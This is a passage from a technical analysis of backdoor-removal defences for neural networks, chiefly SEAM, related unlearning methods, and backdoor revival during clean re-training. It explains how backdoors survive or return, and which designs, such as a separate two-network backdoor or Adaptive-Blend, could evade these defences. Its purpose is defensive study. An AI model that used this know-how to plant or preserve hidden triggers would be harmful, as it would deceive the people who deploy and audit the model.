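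The obvious alternative is training a new network from scratch. A ResNet18 trained only on 10% of the CIFAR-10 data reached 71.79% accuracy, while a network treated with SEAM reached 91.43%. Zhu and colleagues report a larger gap on handwritten digits, where training from scratch on 6,000 pictures reached just 31.25%. That figure is implausibly low for an easy dataset and suggests something went wrong with the baseline.

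### Early features survive

SEAM can restore accuracy from so little data because the forgetting step leaves much of the network intact. Zhu and colleagues checked this with centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same pictures. Let each row of a table X contain one layer's responses to one picture in the original network, and let Y contain the same layer's responses in the altered network. After subtracting the average from each column, the simplest version of the measure is

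similarity = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the layer arranges the pictures in the same way in both networks, and 0 means that the two arrangements have nothing in common.

In a VGG16, forgetting barely changed the layers nearest the input, and the change grew from layer to layer toward the output. Early layers detect edges, textures and simple shapes, which are useful whatever the labels are, and a few updates are enough to scramble how the last layers use these features. Recovery therefore has to rebuild only the later layers. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, recovery took about 0.2 hours, compared with three hours for full training.

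The same property limits what SEAM can achieve against a backdoor. In the toy network, forgetting and recovery would change a but could leave b, the early layer's detection of the patch, almost unchanged. The similarity measurements can't show directly whether this happens, because Zhu and colleagues made them on clean pictures, which contain no trigger. But they also conclude that SEAM disables a backdoor rather than removing every trace of it, and they revived treated backdoors by fine-tuning on data that included triggered pictures.

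An attacker could also separate the backdoor from the rest of the network. Zhu and colleagues expect SEAM to fail against a model made of two complete networks, one for the main task and one for the backdoor, with a switch that responds to the trigger. TrojanNet has a separate patch detector, but SEAM still works against it, presumably because the detector and the main network share the final layer. A model with two complete networks would look unusual to anyone who inspected its structure, and an attacker could not create it by poisoning data alone.

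### Forgetting can spare the backdoor

SEAM works only if the forgetting step removes the backdoor along with the main task, as it did in one of Zhu and colleagues' tests. They started with a VGG-16 that had 92% accuracy and an ASR of 99%. In each of ten runs, they trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean pictures, which took only four updates at their batch size of 256, and gave wrong labels to a larger share of the pictures each time. As the share rose to 100%, accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, and ASR fell slightly faster.

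Xie and colleagues used almost the same procedure and found that the backdoor could survive it. They trained backdoored networks for one epoch on clean pictures with wrong labels, at a learning rate of 0.0001. For all twelve attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about 50 points while ASR hardly changed. The result also held on a traffic-sign dataset, on ImageNet and with a second network design, and it held whether they chose the wrong labels at random or moved every label to the next class. At a learning rate of 0.001, both accuracy and ASR fell to nearly zero.

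Xie and colleagues conclude that the learning rate probably explains the difference from SEAM. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) supports their basic finding with a related technique. It used 500 clean pictures to remove most of a network's clean performance while keeping its ASR high.

This matters for SEAM because its stopping rule depends only on clean accuracy. Forgetting might end while the backdoor still works, and the recovery step would then restore accuracy to a network that still has the backdoor. Xie and colleagues did not test that outcome, and their networks were still at roughly 40% accuracy. SEAM's threshold for ten classes is 20%, so it would have continued training. Even so, a defender who chooses a cautious learning rate to protect the main task may preserve the backdoor.

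Xie and colleagues used this effect to detect triggered inputs. A network that has forgotten its main task but not its backdoor will usually classify a triggered image the same way as the original network, but a clean image differently. Their detector combines this comparison with a network fine-tuned on clean data, and it cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 5.1% by rejecting suspicious inputs. This protects the original network during use but doesn't remove its backdoor.

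Other methods use forgetting to find the weights responsible for a backdoor. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning*, raise the loss on clean pictures until accuracy is close to guessing, and record how far the weights of each neuron in the final layer have moved. They flag neurons with unusually large changes and restore all the original weights. They then reset only the flagged neurons and retrain them, with a penalty that pushes the new weights in the opposite direction from the old ones. On CIFAR-10, the final layer has ten neurons, one for each class, so the method mostly changes how the network uses its features and does not directly target early trigger detectors. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) also raises the loss until accuracy drops to 10%, but its recovery step adjusts a mask over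 the network's filters, which can switch individual filters off.

### Backdoors that resist SEAM

In tests on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues tried several kinds of backdoor that they expected to be difficult. They used 1% of the training data for recovery instead of 10%. The ranges below cover four network designs, all of which kept at least 90% clean accuracy.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after |
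|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 87.70–99.87% | 7.19–9.34% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 97.83–99.12% | 21.56–23.02% |
| Natural, recovery on training pictures | 71.93–84.73% | 43.15–59.61% |
| Natural, recovery on test pictures | 71.93–84.73% | 28.73–34.40% |

Like SIG, the label-consistent attack puts triggers only on pictures of the target class. Zhu and colleagues consider it harder for SEAM than Reflection and TrojanNet because a higher attack success rate (ASR) remains. However, they compare results with 1% recovery data to results with 10%. At 1%, SEAM's Fidelity on a ResNet18 was 90.57% for the label-consistent attack and 89.04% for TrojanNet, so there is no sign that the label-consistent attack is harder.

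Adaptive-Blend appears to be harder to remove. It makes triggered and clean pictures produce similar activations in the network's internal layers, so the backdoor relies on much the same features as the main task. Retraining the main task may therefore rebuild some of the backdoor, or part of the backdoor may have survived the forgetting step. We can't distinguish between these explanations using ASR figures from only before and after the whole treatment.

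A natural backdoor is a pattern that pushes many pictures towards one class because of what the network learned in ordinary training, without anyone having planted it. Zhu and colleagues found such patterns by searching for them. A network that relearns the main task from similar pictures might relearn some of these weaknesses too. It is also unclear what could serve as a never-backdoored control, because even a clean network may have natural backdoors.

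Recovery on 1,000 test pictures, which the network had not seen in training, left less of the natural backdoors than recovery on training pictures. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unseen data works better. They describe the test pictures as equal to 1% of the training data, but 1,000 is 2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, so some of the improvement may come from having twice as much data.

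Entangled watermarks mainly increase the amount of data SEAM needs to restore a model's accuracy. Such a watermark is a backdoor that proves who made the model, and the owner ties it to the main task so that removing it also damages the model. After SEAM, a watermarked digit classifier had at most 95% accuracy when the recovery set was 6% of the training data or less. With 10%, accuracy returned to 99%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 54% with up to 5% recovery data and returned to its original 60% with 8%.

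### Contaminated recovery data and an outside test

The recovery step also assumes that its data is clean. Zhu and colleagues tested this by putting triggered pictures into a recovery set of 5,000. One triggered picture reduced average Fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%, and fifty reduced it to 65%. If clean accuracy stayed about the same, the drop to 65% means that ASR rose by roughly a third of its full range. An owner who drew 5,000 recovery pictures from a training set with a 5% poisoning rate would get about 250 triggered ones. The experiment had no control network that had never been backdoored, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in ASR came from remnants of the old backdoor and how much came from new learning.

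In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested SEAM independently on a neural network that detects botnet traffic. The attacker had put triggers in harmless traffic without changing any labels, so that malicious traffic with the trigger would pass as harmless. SEAM failed when the clean dataset was 1% the size of the training set. With 5%, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% it did better but did not stop the attack completely.

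These results are much worse than those on images. Severi and colleagues had to adapt SEAM to a task with only two classes, where each example has just one wrong label. The forgetting step therefore teaches the network to reverse its original answers instead of training it on fresh random labels. This alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since SEAM reached a Fidelity of 88% to 89% on TrojAI's sentiment models, which also have two classes. The botnet classifier works on hand-designed measurements of network traffic, and it may have fewer general-purpose early features to preserve. Severi and colleagues were also presenting a rival defence that needs no clean data, and they tested SEAM on only one security task. Their result is still a practical warning, because experts have to check security data by hand, which can make even a 5% clean set expensive to assemble.

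## What does competition between tasks in a shared network predict?

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why SEAM should work. They treat ordinary classification and the backdoor as two tasks that share one set of weights, so training on either task can change the network's answers on the other.

The argument applies to a simplified network that behaves like a linear model, so it is easy to check by hand. It is weaker than it looks, because in this network forgetting first often leads to exactly the same weights as plain fine-tuning.

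### A network as a linear model

The output of a real network depends on its weights in a complicated way, but small changes to the weights have a nearly proportional effect. Near some starting weights w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + φ(x) · (w − w₀)

Here w is the current set of weights and φ(x) is the gradient of the output at w₀, a list with one number for each weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In this theory, the numbers in φ(x) are the "features" of x. The approximation keeps them fixed, so training changes only how much each feature counts, as in linear regression.

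The neural tangent kernel compares the features of two inputs:

k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

The kernel k(x, x′) determines how much training on x′ changes the output on x. A gradient step on x′ changes the weights by some multiple of φ(x′), so it changes the output on x by the same multiple of k(x, x′). If the kernel is zero, training on x′ has no effect on the output on x. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) uses this model to study networks that learn several tasks in turn. It relies on earlier proofs that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training. In a real network, the kernel changes to some extent.

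Suppose a backdoored network has two features, one measuring ordinary picture content and the other measuring the attacker's patch, with weights (1, −2). A clean input with features (1, 0) gets an output of 1, the correct answer. The same input with the patch has features (1, 1) and gets 1 − 2 = −1, the attacker's answer. The kernel between these two inputs is 1, because the patched picture still contains the original picture.

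### How much does a new task disturb an old one?

The central formula in SEAM's analysis comes from Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. They define forgetting as the sum, over old inputs, of the squared change in a network's outputs after it trains on a new task.

Suppose a network with weights w_old trains on new inputs F with labels y. The residual r = y − f_old(F) lists the errors it makes on them at the start. Bennani and colleagues assume that training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ‖w − w_old‖², which grows as the weights move away from their old values. In the linear model, training then ends at

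w_new − w_old = φ(F)ᵀ (φ(F) φ(F)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r

The table φ(F) has one row of features for each training input, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The product φ(F) φ(F)ᵀ contains the kernel between every pair of training inputs, and its inverse corrects for inputs that repeat one another. That inverse does not exist if some inputs are entirely redundant, so Bennani and colleagues add λI, which increases each diagonal entry by a small number λ.

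The change in output on any other inputs X follows by multiplying by their features:

forgetting on X = ‖ φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ (φ(F) φ(F)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r ‖²

Fine-tuning causes no forgetting if the residual is zero, which is why training on clean pictures that a network already classifies well causes so little. It also causes none if the cross-kernel φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ is zero, because then the new inputs share no features with the old ones.

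Doan and colleagues rewrite the formula to show what the two sets of inputs share. A standard decomposition splits each table of features into three parts, φ(X) = U_X Σ_X V_Xᵀ. The columns of V_X are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, the diagonal entries of Σ_X give the strength of each direction in the data, and U_X records how the individual inputs combine them. With the same decomposition for F, the formula becomes

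forgetting on X = ‖ U_X Σ_X (V_Xᵀ V_F) Σ_F (Σ_F² + λI)⁻¹ U_Fᵀ r ‖²

The overlap matrix, V_Xᵀ V_F, measures feature overlap, which is how much two sets of inputs depend on the same directions in the weights. Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so they range from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for shared ones. When a network learns several tasks in turn, Doan and colleagues add up the changes before squaring them, because a later task can cancel a change that an earlier one caused.

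High overlap therefore makes forgetting possible, and the residual determines whether it happens. Doan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits fit this. Networks trained on a series of tasks lost an average of 29.57 points of accuracy on earlier tasks when each new task rotated the digits to a different angle. They lost 14.88 points when each new task scrambled the pixels in a different way, which presumably leaves the tasks with less in common.

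The measure counts any change in output as forgetting, even one that strengthens the hidden behaviour. In the two-feature example, suppose a defender trains the network to output 0 on the clean input (1, 0). The residual is −1 and the weights move from (1, −2) to (0, −2). The output on the triggered input falls from −1 to −2, so the formula gives a forgetting of 1, although the network now gives the attacker's answer more strongly.

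### SEAM's two theorems

Zhu and colleagues derive one theorem for each step of SEAM. By their Theorem 4, for a fixed set of training pictures, random wrong labels maximise forgetting on any input, including triggered inputs the defender has never seen.

According to Theorem 5, how much the network's output on a set of inputs changes during recovery depends on how much those inputs overlap with the recovery data. Clean test pictures overlap strongly with that data, so recovery should restore the right answers on them. Zhu and colleagues argue that triggered inputs overlap only slightly, so recovery should leave the backdoor forgotten.

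These claims are hard to reconcile. SEAM uses clean pictures of the same kind for forgetting and recovery, so triggered inputs overlap about as much with the forgetting data as with the recovery data. If the overlap is too low for recovery to affect triggered inputs, forgetting won't affect them either, and the backdoor survives. But when there is enough overlap for forgetting to disrupt the backdoor, recovery can affect it too.

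The problem is clearest in the model that Zhu and colleagues expect to defeat SEAM, where the backdoor has a complete network of its own. On a clean picture, that network contributes nothing to the output, so its weights receive no gradient and the overlap is as low as it can be. SEAM would fail here because forgetting could not affect the backdoor, yet according to Theorem 5 this should be the ideal case for SEAM, since recovery could not revive the backdoor.

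A single number for overlap also doesn't show which features the inputs share. In the example, the clean input (1, 0) and the triggered input (1, 1) are at an angle of 45 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.71. This overlap is substantial, and training on the clean input changes the output on the triggered one. But the overlap comes entirely from ordinary picture content, so the weight on the patch stays at −2.

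If recovery leaves the network's responses to triggered inputs unchanged, as the theorem implies, the repaired network should still give those inputs the scrambled answers it learned during forgetting. It would no longer label a cat image with the trigger patch "airplane", but it would seldom label it "cat" either. Robust accuracy would test this directly, but Zhu and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, attack success rate (ASR) and the combination of the two.

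### The largest error need not cause the most forgetting

The proof of Theorem 4 has a separate problem. It uses the fact that if a square table of numbers M is symmetric and invertible, the length of Mr lies between two fixed multiples of the length of r. Zhu and colleagues apply this to both tables in the forgetting formula and conclude that a larger residual raises both the lowest and the highest possible amount of forgetting. They then show that a wrong label gives the largest possible residual for each picture.

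The fact applies to the inverse, (φ(F) φ(F)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹, but generally not to the cross-kernel φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ, which has one row for each input in X and one column for each training picture. For one triggered input and 50 training pictures, it has one row and 50 columns, so it isn't square. Some patterns of error across the pictures then cancel out completely and cause no forgetting on that input, however large the errors are.

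This can happen in the two-feature example. Add another clean input with features (1, 0.5), perhaps a picture with a pale corner that slightly resembles the patch. Its correct output is 1, but the backdoored network gives it 1 − 1 = 0. With λ = 0, training on both clean inputs changes the output on the triggered input by

−r₁ + 2r₂

where r₁ is the residual on (1, 0) and r₂ the residual on (1, 0.5). If both clean inputs get the wrong label −1, the residuals are −2 and −1, and the change is 2 − 2 = 0. If the defender instead trains both towards an output of 0, the residuals are only −1 and 0, but the change is 1. The squared residual is five times as large with the wrong labels, and the forgetting is zero.

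The upper limit on forgetting still rises with the size of the residual. If every residual doubles, forgetting exactly quadruples. This supports SEAM's general idea that wrong labels can move a network much further than correct ones, but it doesn't show that random wrong labels are the best choice against an unknown backdoor.

The example also shows that forgetting on triggered inputs is a poor guide to what remains after recovery. Training with the wrong label −1 on both clean inputs moves the weights from (1, −2) to (−1, 0). The triggered input still gets −1, so the formula gives zero forgetting. But the backdoor is gone, because every input with the same ordinary content now gets −1 and the patch has no effect.

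### When both routes end at the same weights

A defender needs to know whether forgetting followed by recovery gives a better result than fine-tuning alone. In the linear model, suppose recovery minimises the squared error by gradient descent, without a penalty, until it converges. If the features of the forgetting inputs are linear combinations of the features of the recovery inputs, the final weights are exactly the same with or without the forgetting step.

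The reason is that each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs' features to the weights. Split the weights into a part that lies along the recovery inputs' features and a part perpendicular to all of them. Recovery cannot change the perpendicular part. It changes the other part until the error is as small as possible, and only one setting of that part achieves this, wherever training started. In symbols,

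final weights = (perpendicular part of the starting weights) + (part that the recovery data determines)

Forgetting also moves the weights only along the features of its own training inputs. If those features are linear combinations of the recovery inputs' features, forgetting doesn't change the part of the weights perpendicular to them all, and recovery then overwrites everything that forgetting changed. This holds for any forgetting labels and any number of forgetting steps.

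The table gives three cases, all starting from weights (1, −2). Forgetting trains the network to output 0 for the forgetting inputs, and recovery trains it to output the correct value, 1, for the recovery inputs.

| Forgetting inputs | Recovery inputs | Weights after fine-tuning on the recovery inputs only | Weights after forgetting, then recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −2), backdoor works | (1, −2), backdoor works |
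| (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) | (1, 0), backdoor gone | (1, 0), backdoor gone |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, −2), backdoor works | (1, 0), backdoor gone |

When the clean data contains only (1, 0), forgetting moves the weights to (0, −2) and recovery moves them back to (1, −2). The weight on the patch stays at −2 throughout, so the backdoor returns in full as soon as the main task is recovered. Fine-tuning alone does not change the weights, because the network already gives the right output for (1, 0).

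If the clean data also contains (1, 0.5), both routes remove the backdoor. Only the weights (1, 0) give an output of 1 on both clean inputs, and they also give the correct output of 1 on the triggered input. The clean data alone is enough to remove the backdoor here because it includes an input that partly resembles the trigger and that the backdoored network gets wrong.

Forgetting makes a difference only when it trains on an input that recovery does not include. Training the outputs for both inputs towards 0 moves the weights to (0, 0). Recovery on (1, 0) then restores the weight on ordinary content but cannot restore the weight on the patch, because the patch is absent from that input.

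Even this depends on the outputs the defender chooses for the forgetting step. Training (1, 0) towards 0 and (1, 0.5) towards −1 gives weights of (0, −2), and recovery brings the backdoor back. Equal outputs work because the two inputs differ only in the patch, so fitting both drives the weight on the patch to zero. SEAM's changing wrong labels likewise push the network towards similar outputs on all its forgetting pictures. That may be a better argument for random labels than the size of the residual.

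### What could explain SEAM's advantage?

SEAM did much better than fine-tuning in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but their fine-tuning baseline was probably too weak. If part of that advantage is real, it must come from something the exact result leaves out.

SEAM's forgetting pictures almost certainly have some features outside the range covered by its recovery pictures, but this seems unlikely to remove a backdoor reliably. The two sets have no pictures in common, and the features of 5,000 recovery pictures, with ten outputs each, can cover at most 50,000 directions, while a ResNet-18 has about eleven million weights. But to remove a backdoor this way, the features of 50 clean forgetting pictures would have to overlap with the trigger's features in directions that 5,000 similar pictures miss.

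Stopping recovery early may also leave some effects of forgetting in place, because recovery corrects features that are strong in the clean data quickly and weak ones slowly. Suppose both clean inputs are in both sets and gradient steps have size 0.4. If forgetting has run to completion at (0, 0), three recovery steps bring the triggered input to 1.15, safely on the correct side. Three steps of fine-tuning from (1, −2) leave it at −0.19.

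That comparison leaves out the steps spent on forgetting, which is slow for the same weak features. Three forgetting steps followed by three recovery steps leave the triggered input at −0.01, hardly better than the −0.03 after six steps of fine-tuning. SEAM's schedule also doesn't fit this explanation, because its recovery stage is far longer than its forgetting stage.

Regularisation has a similar effect to early stopping. Bennani and colleagues' penalty pulls the weights during recovery towards those that forgetting produced. Along a direction of strength s in the recovery data, a fraction λ / (λ + s²) of the change from forgetting remains. The fraction is close to 1 for weak directions and close to 0 for strong ones. But the procedure Zhu and colleagues describe has no such penalty.

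The most likely explanation for any advantage SEAM has over fine-tuning is that the features change during training. For the weights of a network's final layer, the features in φ(x) are the activations of the layer before it. Zhu and colleagues measured similarity and found that forgetting altered the later layers of a VGG16 most. The network therefore enters recovery with different features from the original, and the same clean pictures can lead it to a different solution. The theory that Zhu and colleagues use to justify SEAM does not cover this change in features.

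Bennani and colleagues tested how far features stay fixed in practice. They used a training method that stores the features of old examples and removes any part of a new update that lies along them. If features never changed, recomputing the stored ones after each task would make no difference. On rotated digits, recomputing them cut average forgetting from 17.77 to 8.57 percentage points. On a dataset of bird photographs, it made almost no difference: average forgetting was 12.99 points without recomputing and 12.89 with it.

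Their networks had about twice as many weights as training examples per task for the digits and 1,166 times as many for the birds. A ResNet-18 has about 2,200 weights for each of SEAM's 5,000 recovery pictures, so by this measure its features should hardly move. However, the ratio leaves out the size of the errors that drive training, and these are very large when a network that was almost always right is trained on wrong labels. The changes in VGG16's later layers suggest that its features did move.

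### A backdoor with its own detector

TrojanNet is a useful test because its patch detector is separate from the main network until the final layer. A clean picture should barely activate the patch detector, so the linear theory predicts that clean training will leave the detector's weights almost unchanged. SEAM nevertheless suppressed the backdoor in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

The shared final layer explains only half of this. Suppose the output is c × (h + g), where h is the main network's signal, g is the detector's signal and c is a weight in the final layer. On clean pictures g is zero, but training still changes c. If forgetting reduces c to zero, both the main task and the backdoor stop working. Recovery then has to raise c again to restore the main task, which also restores the backdoor.

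A real final layer has thousands of weights, so recovery can restore the main task with a combination of weights that responds differently to the detector's signal. The exact result above suggests that recovery is unlikely to find such a combination if the main network's activations are the same as before. If forgetting has changed those activations, the old final-layer weights no longer fit them and recovery has to find new ones. SEAM's success against TrojanNet therefore also suggests that changes in the activations matter, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this directly.

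The SEAM paper concedes that a two-network model could escape SEAM. Such a model has no shared layer for clean training to disturb. Both the linear theory and a theory with changing features predict that the backdoor would survive, because weights that receive no gradient cannot change.

### Matching the unlearning task to the backdoor

The 2026 analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a different group from SEAM's developers, uses the same linear theory but makes a different recommendation. It treats the network's history as three tasks in sequence: learning to classify clean pictures, learning the backdoor, and unlearning. Unlearning is complete only if the last task exactly cancels the backdoor task's changes on triggered inputs and changes nothing on clean ones.

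Zhu and colleagues conclude that the features of the unlearning inputs should be parallel to the weight change that created the backdoor and perpendicular to the weight change from learning the clean task. In the two-feature example, if the network had weights (1, 0) before the attack, the backdoor changed them by (0, −2). The ideal unlearning input therefore has features (0, 1), which represent the patch with no ordinary content. The backdoored network outputs −2 for this input. Training that output towards 0 moves the weights from (1, −2) to (1, 0), which removes the backdoor without affecting the main task.

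Clean pictures are close to the worst choice by this standard. The proof assumes that their features are perpendicular to the weight change that created the backdoor. If this were exactly true and features stayed fixed, no training on clean pictures could remove a backdoor, whatever their labels. Plain fine-tuning does remove several kinds of backdoor, so at least one of these assumptions often fails.

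The proof's conclusion that unlearning must exactly reverse the weight change from the backdoor task is also too strong. To match the clean network's outputs on a limited set of inputs, any remaining difference in weights only has to be perpendicular to those inputs' features. In a network with millions of weights, many solutions meet this condition.

Real networks learn the clean task and the backdoor at the same time, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether it is reasonable to treat the two as learned one after the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, learning both tasks together, the backdoor first, or the clean task first. All three networks ended with similar clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). When the backdoor came first, its ASR stayed high through 80 more epochs of training on the full clean data.

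Zhu and colleagues kept 1% of the poisoned pictures in the clean phase to limit interference between the tasks. These made up about 50 pictures, or 0.1% of the data in that phase, so the network was still being trained on the backdoor. The experiment supports the claim that the order of the tasks can change without much effect on the result, but it can't show whether clean training alone would have left the backdoor in place.

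A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot build the ideal unlearning input, so Zhu and colleagues search for a substitute. They make small changes to clean pictures until the backdoored network gives the attacker's answer, while trying to preserve what each picture shows. They then train the network to give the altered pictures their true labels. When the defender doesn't know the target class either, the method searches for changes that lead to any wrong answer. In tests of this version against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 99.64% to 1.41%, and average clean accuracy from 89.91% to 85.60%.

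The theory correctly predicts when removing a backdoor will substantially reduce clean accuracy. If the backdoor relies on the same features as the main task, no input can be parallel to one and perpendicular to the other, so unlearning the backdoor must also damage the main task. Zhu and colleagues built two such attacks by training the network to represent triggered pictures much like clean pictures of the target class. Their method still reduced ASR to 2.30% and 9.60%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

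They also adjusted the method to the attack. The setting that limits how far the altered pictures may depart from clean features was 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG and several others. A defender who doesn't know the attack would not know which value to use. They did not include SEAM in their comparison, so there is no direct test of whether altered pictures with true labels work better than clean pictures with wrong ones.

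## Can re-training on clean data bring the behaviour back by itself?

A repair that deletes or scrambles weights usually lowers clean accuracy too, so the defender then tries to restore it by re-training on clean data. If the attack success rate (ASR) rises during this re-training, new triggered pictures can't be the cause, because the clean data contains none.

Clean training can revive a backdoor when the repair deleted weights that the main task also uses. In the TrojanNet example, the backdoor and the main task share a final weight. If a repair sets that weight to zero, clean training raises it again because the main task needs it, and the backdoor returns too. If the repair had disabled the patch detector instead, clean pictures would have produced no gradient to restore it.

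### Recovery after deleting suspect weights

Lin and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) before and after recovery. Their method raises the loss on clean pictures until accuracy drops to 10% and records how far each weight moves. It then returns to the original backdoored network, selects the 15% of neurons that changed most, and sets to zero the 70% of their weights that moved most. This works because the neurons that change most when a network forgets clean pictures also tend to change most when it forgets triggered ones. Recovery consists of 20 epochs of training on 5% of the clean data.

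They compared two kinds of recovery on CIFAR-10. The table shows ASR at each stage.

| Attack | After deletion | After ordinary recovery | After recovery with a gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 0.00% | 6.39% | 2.61% |
| LF | 0.00% | 5.57% | 2.64% |
| SSBA | 0.00% | 7.6% | 1.66% |

Clean accuracy rose from 81–83% after deletion to 90.66–91.61% after either kind of recovery. ASR also rose in all four networks, and more so without the penalty. For SSBA, an ASR of 7.6% is about 684 of the 9,000 test pictures that don't show airplanes, still far below the 97.86% before the repair. The three backdoors that came back most are the same three that survived plain fine-tuning.

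The gradient penalty comes from another of Lin and colleagues' observations, that gradients are larger in a backdoored network than in a clean one during forgetting. They reasoned that keeping gradients small during recovery would hold the backdoor down, so they minimise

clean loss + λ × (size of the clean loss's gradient)

Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would need second derivatives, so Lin and colleagues instead mix two ordinary gradients, one at the current weights and one at weights shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The shifted gradient makes up a share α = 0.7 of the mixture. With α = 1, this would be the basic form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which Zhu and colleagues found can suppress backdoors without any deletion. The penalty may therefore be removing remnants of the backdoor as well as preventing its return. Lin and colleagues' ablation can't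 separate these effects because it has no run with the penalty but without the deletion.

### How much of the rise is ordinary error?

A never-backdoored network with 91% accuracy should have an ASR of about 1.0% if its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Real mistakes are less even, and the ASR of Min and colleagues' clean network was up to 1.6 times the even-spread estimate for its accuracy. A plausible ASR range for Lin and colleagues' recovered networks is therefore 1.0% to 1.7%.

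The BadNets result of 1.69% is just inside this range, so it may not show any revival. Lin and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 for BadNets, and ASR stayed between 1.26% and 1.63% with no clear trend. This would make sense if little of the backdoor was left to suppress. The other three results are well above the range.

The penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, so ordinary error should be about the same with and without it. But ASR for SSBA was 1.66% with the penalty and 7.6% without it. Most of this difference probably comes from how the networks respond to the trigger, though Lin and colleagues report no error bars, and chance variation between runs could account for some of it.

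The starting point of 0.00% also makes the rise look larger than it is. By the same estimate, a network with 81% to 83% accuracy should call about 2% of triggered pictures airplanes. An ASR of zero suggests that the deletion made the network less likely than a clean one to answer "airplane", at least on triggered pictures. Some of the later rise may just be a return to the normal rate.

A proper control would put a never-backdoored network through the same deletion and recovery, then test it on the same triggered pictures. Any rise in its ASR would be ordinary error, and only the excess in the backdoored network would count as revival. Lin and colleagues did apply their full method to a clean network, but they report the results only in a bar chart, which is too coarse to show a difference of a few points. The chart also doesn't cover recovery without the penalty.

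A cheaper correction is to count only the pictures whose classification the trigger changes. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, define a flip rate:

flip rate = (non-target pictures that get the target answer only with the trigger) / (all non-target pictures)

On a two-class set of tissue images, one attack that had largely failed had an ordinary ASR of 57.02% but a flip rate of only 1.89%. Much of the gap arises because the ordinary ASR here includes pictures that already belong to the target class. The flip rate excludes mistakes the network makes anyway, but a faint cartoon over the whole picture might confuse any network, so the comparison still needs a control network that was never backdoored.

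### The same measurement after pruning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* includes a similar test. The method normally only switches off suspect filters, but one experiment added fine-tuning on 500 clean pictures. All four networks tested had a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned training pictures | Accuracy, before → after fine-tuning | ASR, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
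| 5,000 | 92.22% → 92.64% | 0.2% → 3.78% |
| 2,500 | 90.26% → 90.18% | 0.32% → 2.51% |
| 500 | 84.8% → 86.59% | 5.29% → 4.45% |
| 250 | 56.32% → 77.29% | 0% → 0.46% |

Better accuracy can't explain the increase in ASR in the network with 5,000 poisoned pictures, because its accuracy hardly changed. Evenly spread errors would produce an ASR of only about 0.8%, so the backdoor probably revived to some extent. In the network with 250 poisoned pictures, accuracy rose by 21 points and ASR by less than half a point, so regaining the main task doesn't always bring back the backdoor. This experiment had no never-backdoored control either.

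A high ASR after recovery can also mean that the backdoor was never removed. In another experiment from the same paper, the forgetting step barely affected the backdoor's features, and they were still there when recovery could adjust every weight. SEAM's remaining ASR of up to 3.67% on CIFAR-10 could also come from a backdoor that returned or one that was never fully removed, because Zhu and colleagues' main results don't include the ASR between forgetting and recovery.

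### Longer and gentler recovery

If recovery revives part of a backdoor, a longer recovery might revive the rest, but neither of these papers tracked ASR through a long recovery. Lin and colleagues always stopped after 20 epochs, and the pruning experiment gives only one ASR figure after fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues' tests with different amounts of clean data give indirect evidence. With 20 epochs and a batch size of 256, recovery takes about 20 steps on 0.5% of the data and 400 steps on 10%. With the gradient penalty, the average attack success rate (ASR) over eight attacks was 2.93% on 0.5% of the data, 2.87% on 1%, 2.18% on 5% and 2.99% on 10%. ASR did not rise or fall steadily as the number of steps increased twentyfold. The number of distinct images also increased, so this isn't a clean test of training duration.

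The learning rate mattered much more. These results also include the penalty:

| Learning rate | Average accuracy | Average ASR | Blended ASR | LF ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.83% | 15.37% | 29.33% | 37.03% |
| 0.001 | 92.50% | 7.12% | 15.19% | 11.98% |
| 0.01 | 91.70% | 2.18% | 2.61% | 2.64% |
| 0.1 | 79.43% | 6.69% | 0.57% | 3.50% |

Lin and colleagues don't list the ASR before recovery for this test. If the deletion again reduced Blended and LF to 0.00%, gentle recovery brought back about a third of each backdoor. This may be because small steps restore accuracy by using the weights that the deletion left in place, including some that the backdoor used, while larger steps also change those weights. The average ASR at a learning rate of 0.1 is high mainly because of the Trojan attack, which had an ASR of 32.87%. A defender who chose the learning rate by clean accuracy would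 pick 0.001 and leave Blended at 15.19%.

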